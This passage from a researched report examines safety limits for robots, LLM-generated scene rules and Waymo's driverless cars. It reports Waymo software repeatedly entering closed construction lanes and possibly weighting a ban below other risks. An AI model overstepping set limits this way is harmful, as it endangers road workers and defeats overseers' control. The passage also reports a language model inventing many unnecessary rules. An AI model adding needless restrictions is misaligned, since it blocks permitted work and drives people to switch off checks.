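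The rule itself also needs checking, because it allows only half a braking distance for the person's movement while the robot brakes. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second and stops within 0.4 seconds, over 0.2 metres, while a person walks towards it at 1.5 metres per second. With T at 58 milliseconds, the rule requires a separation of about 0.44 metres. But the person walks 0.6 metres during the braking alone, so about 0.94 metres is needed, and at 0.44 metres the two would collide while the robot was still moving. Redundant hardware would not prevent this, because it would enforce the same short distance. Huang and colleagues do not claim full certification for their prototype.

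They also tested whether learned models could recognise hazards that depend on meaning, such as an object that doesn't belong in the workspace or a worker behaving dangerously. The models averaged 0.68 for objects and 0.75 for behaviour, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.45 on one set of objects. The models ran on a separate workstation and did not control the robot.

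### Rules from the objects in a scene

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, use a language model to write rules for a particular scene. Software builds a three-dimensional map from depth-camera images, and a vision model labels each object. The researchers ask GPT-4o about one combination of objects and position at a time, such as whether a cup of water may pass above a laptop, and take the majority of several answers. If the answer is no, the software extends the laptop's shape upwards into a column, and a barrier function keeps the robot's hand out of it. GPT-4o's answers also determine whether the robot should approach an object more cautiously and whether it may tilt what it is holding.

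A person steered the arm through 40 runs under each of three conditions. For some of the objects, the table gives the share of time spent breaking any rule.

| Object held, and objects in the scene | No filter | Collision filter only | With rules from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sponge; books | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Cup of water; books | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Lit candle; laptop and books | 65% | 51% | 0% |
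| Knife; balloons and paper towel | 49% | 31% | 0% |

An ordinary collision filter treats the air above a book as free space, which is safe when carrying a sponge but not a cup of water. The zeros in the last column mean that the barrier function enforced every rule it received, so the remaining risk lies in the labels and the rules. On a separate set of more than 50 rules, GPT-4o found 99% of the necessary ones, but 40% of the rules it produced were unnecessary. When the researchers asked for all the rules at once, it found only 78% of the necessary ones. They had adjusted the prompt until GPT-4o was accurate enough on a validation set, so it may do worse in an unfamiliar kitchen.

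The rule against tilting is weaker than the others because a strict version could have left the robot with no permitted movement. Brunke and colleagues instead added it as a penalty that the filter weighs against following the operator's command. *Graph-Fused Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gu, Cheng and Gao, 2026) applies the same combination of language-model rules and barrier functions to two robot arms controlled by a VLA.

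A person can also choose the rules. In *Plug in the Safety Chip* by Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), people state prohibitions in plain language, and the system translates them into temporal logic, a formal notation for statements such as "never turn on the stove before moving the towel". It then removes any action that would break a rule. The system is less likely to invent needless rules this way, but the person may forget a hazard, and the translation may be wrong.

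*Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026) describes narrower checks for a robot that pours liquids and grains. The system rejects any command in an unsupported format, and any movement that the arm can't make or that would cause a collision. Those checks alone would allow a correctly formatted command to pour bleach into a saucepan.

### How long a verdict stays valid

Brunke and colleagues map a scene before the robot starts work and assume that only the robot will move anything. In a real kitchen, somebody may put a phone on a part of the table that the map shows as empty.

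A vision-language model could keep checking the scene, but its answers would lag behind it. Suppose the model needs half a second to classify an object near the arm as a box or a hand, and the robot sends it a picture once a second. Just before a new answer arrives, the latest one describes a picture taken 1.5 seconds ago. In that time, a hand moving at 1 metre per second could have reached the arm from 1.5 metres away.

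If the robot treats every object as a hand, it will stop for every box in its path, but if it relies completely on the latest answer, it may pass within a few centimetres of a hand that has just replaced the box. As a compromise, the required distance can grow as the answer gets older. The robot might keep 5 centimetres from a box, plus 2 for every tenth of a second since the camera took the picture, up to the 30 it would keep from a hand. The distance would be 15 centimetres when the answer arrived and 30 after 1.25 seconds. Engineers have to count from when the picture was taken, because counting from the answer's arrival would understate the information's age by half a second.

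Simple arithmetic determines how the distance grows, but the model still has to distinguish a box from a hand. If it keeps misclassifying the hand as a box, each new classification will shrink the distance again.

Driverless cars also have to keep track of what they can no longer see. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports a collision involving a Waymo car that was following a police officer's directions when the officer was temporarily hidden from view. Waymo finished updating its software on November 6, 2026 and filed a recall on November 19. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus but then drove on while its lights were still flashing.

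In both situations, an order to stop should last until something cancels it, while permission to move should expire quickly. But a car whose stop orders never expired would keep blocking the intersection after the officer left.

### Arms, walking robots and cars

Even a correct limit is of little use if the machine has no safe state to enter when it reaches that limit. A fixed robot arm usually has one, because it can cut the power to its motors and let the brakes hold it still. Holding still is not safe, however, if the arm has trapped somebody's hand. Some chemical reactors still need cooling after a trip has cut off their feed.

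A walking robot falls over if it loses power. ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with this problem, whether they stand on two legs or four or balance on wheels. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US automation association A3, described its status in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. The project was approved in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, and publication is planned for around May 2028. Franklin said that humanoids are on the boundary between the existing standards for industrial and service robots. Sárosi's review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), also found that standards lag behind the technology.

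Limiting a walking robot's speed does little to reduce the energy of a fall. A 60-kilogram robot walking at 0.5 metres per second has 7.5 joules of kinetic energy. If it topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, it releases about 470 joules, roughly 60 times as much. Crouching first would reduce the drop, but the robot needs power, working sensors and fast control to crouch without falling. The Chinese standards call for the robot to update its measurements of its own body at least 200 times a second. Its fallback is therefore a second balancing controller, which is much harder to verify than a brake.

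A car can stop without falling over, but other traffic may hit it. A driver travelling at 30 metres per second needs 120 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared. If a driverless car has stopped in its lane just beyond a bend, that driver may not see it in time.

Stopping has also caused trouble at lower speeds. The Washington Times (2024) reports that seven Waymo cars returning to their depot in San Francisco met a road closure in April 2024. The only way around it was the freeway, which Waymo wasn't allowed to use without a human driver at the time. The cars pulled away from the closure and stopped, blocking several other drivers, and Waymo took up to half an hour to clear the road. If the freeway rule was the reason, as the newspaper suggests, the cars stayed within their limit but had no good place to stop. A passenger told Fortune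 (2025) that during a power cut in December 2025, a Waymo car stopped without warning in front of a crowded intersection where the traffic lights were out.

Continuing to drive can be worse than stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that could detect a flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slow down without stopping, even though the water might be too deep to cross. The right response depends on the depth of the water, the traffic behind and whether the road has a shoulder, so no single state is always safe for the software to choose.

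### Waymo and the closed lanes

Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes in 2026, even though a ban on doing so seems like a limit that engineers can write down. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times in April. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

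Waymo's filing gives two possible causes, which may have acted together. The software may not have recognised the construction zone, or it may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, the software weighed the risk of entering the closed lane against other risks, so the ban on entering it did not work as a hard limit. A hard limit could also be dangerous, because an empty closed lane may be the only way to avoid a collision.

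Waymo suspended driverless freeway trips, changed the software and began resuming them on June 25. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. The company also improved how it identified planned closures in advance.

The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

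On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents had happened after an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrections, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in every market the same day, but continued to test on freeways with trained staff at the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On November 19 it filed a recall that appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. By the end of the month it had no fix beyond keeping the cars off freeways. The DMV will lift its restriction only when Waymo shows that its corrections work.

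Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. This is weak evidence that road workers are safe, since 11 incidents without a collision are consistent with a true risk of almost one collision in every four such incidents. The incidents don't contradict the company's good overall crash record, because a car can be safer than human drivers on average and still handle one rare situation badly.

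The freeway ban is much easier to enforce than a ban on closed lanes, because a car can check its position against a map and doesn't have to recognise cones. But the ban also rules out every freeway trip that would have been safe.

California has another kind of limit that lies between the two. Rules it adopted in April 2026 let officials close an area to autonomous vehicles during an emergency and require any already inside to leave, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A person judges the danger, and the car receives a boundary it can check. Road crews could publish lane closures in the same way, but a car would still have to recognise cones that somebody had moved without updating the map.

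### The cost of needless intervention

A stricter limit may protect people less if they respond by switching it off. Suppose one check catches 99% of hazards when it is on, but interrupts people so often that they disable it 30% of the time. It catches about 69% of hazards overall. A milder check that catches 90% and is off only 2% of the time catches about 88%. Users of coding agents who are tired of permission prompts already start sessions with the checks switched off.

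Engineers also weaken guards to prevent false alarms. Huang and colleagues' system waits two seconds before it treats a sensor as faulty, so that brief glitches don't count as faults. In that time a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 3 metres, and only the other computer is protecting them.

Strict limits don't always slow people down. In a small comparison by Brunke and colleagues, people steering a robot arm completed 120 tasks an hour without the filter and 132 with it, while the share of time they spent breaking the rules fell from 5% to zero. They may have moved faster because they no longer had to steer so carefully. The result might have been different in a cluttered scene with many unnecessary rules.

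A milder response makes false alarms easier to tolerate. Huang and colleagues' robot slows down before a person is close enough to require a stop, and since June, Waymo's cars have slowed down when they might be in a construction zone. For a coding agent, the equivalent is to make an action reversible instead of blocking it.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Plant engineers already count false trips and failures on demand for conventional safety functions. They could do the same for the programs that check a language model's proposals. Process engineers who had no part in writing the rules would judge which proposals in a sample are dangerous, then count the harmless ones the rules blocked and the dangerous ones the rules allowed.

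For coding agents, companies would need to publish how often users switch off the permission gate, alongside its error rates. They should also ask the owners of files and branches to review a sample of the actions the gate allowed, because other reviewers can't always tell which deletions were mistakes.

For robots that handle household objects, people outside the design team could list the hazards in a few hundred real kitchens. Researchers would then count the hazards for which a system wrote no rule, and the robot's needless stops per working hour. A system would have to find about 300 hazards in a row to support a claim that it misses fewer than 1% of them. Makers of walking robots could publish the number of falls per thousand hours, how many of those falls happened within reach of a person, and how often the fallback controller got the robot down safely.

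The failure rate of driverless cars at closed lanes can't be calculated without the number of closures they handled correctly, which is missing. Eleven incidents would be a failure rate of 1.1% if the cars had met 1,000 closures, and 0.011% if they had met 100,000. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) describes the state's annual figures, which cover more than 9 million test miles and the occasions when a safety driver took over. A driverless car has nobody to take over, so its operator would have to report how many closures it entered, how often it stopped needlessly in traffic, and how long each stop lasted.

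Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, argues that Waymo should also explain what happened in such incidents and why, and say when it has made the changes it promises. An explanation would show whether the cars in November failed to recognise the closures or recognised them and drove in anyway. Better perception would help only with the first problem. The second would require Waymo to decide when, if ever, its software may override the limit.
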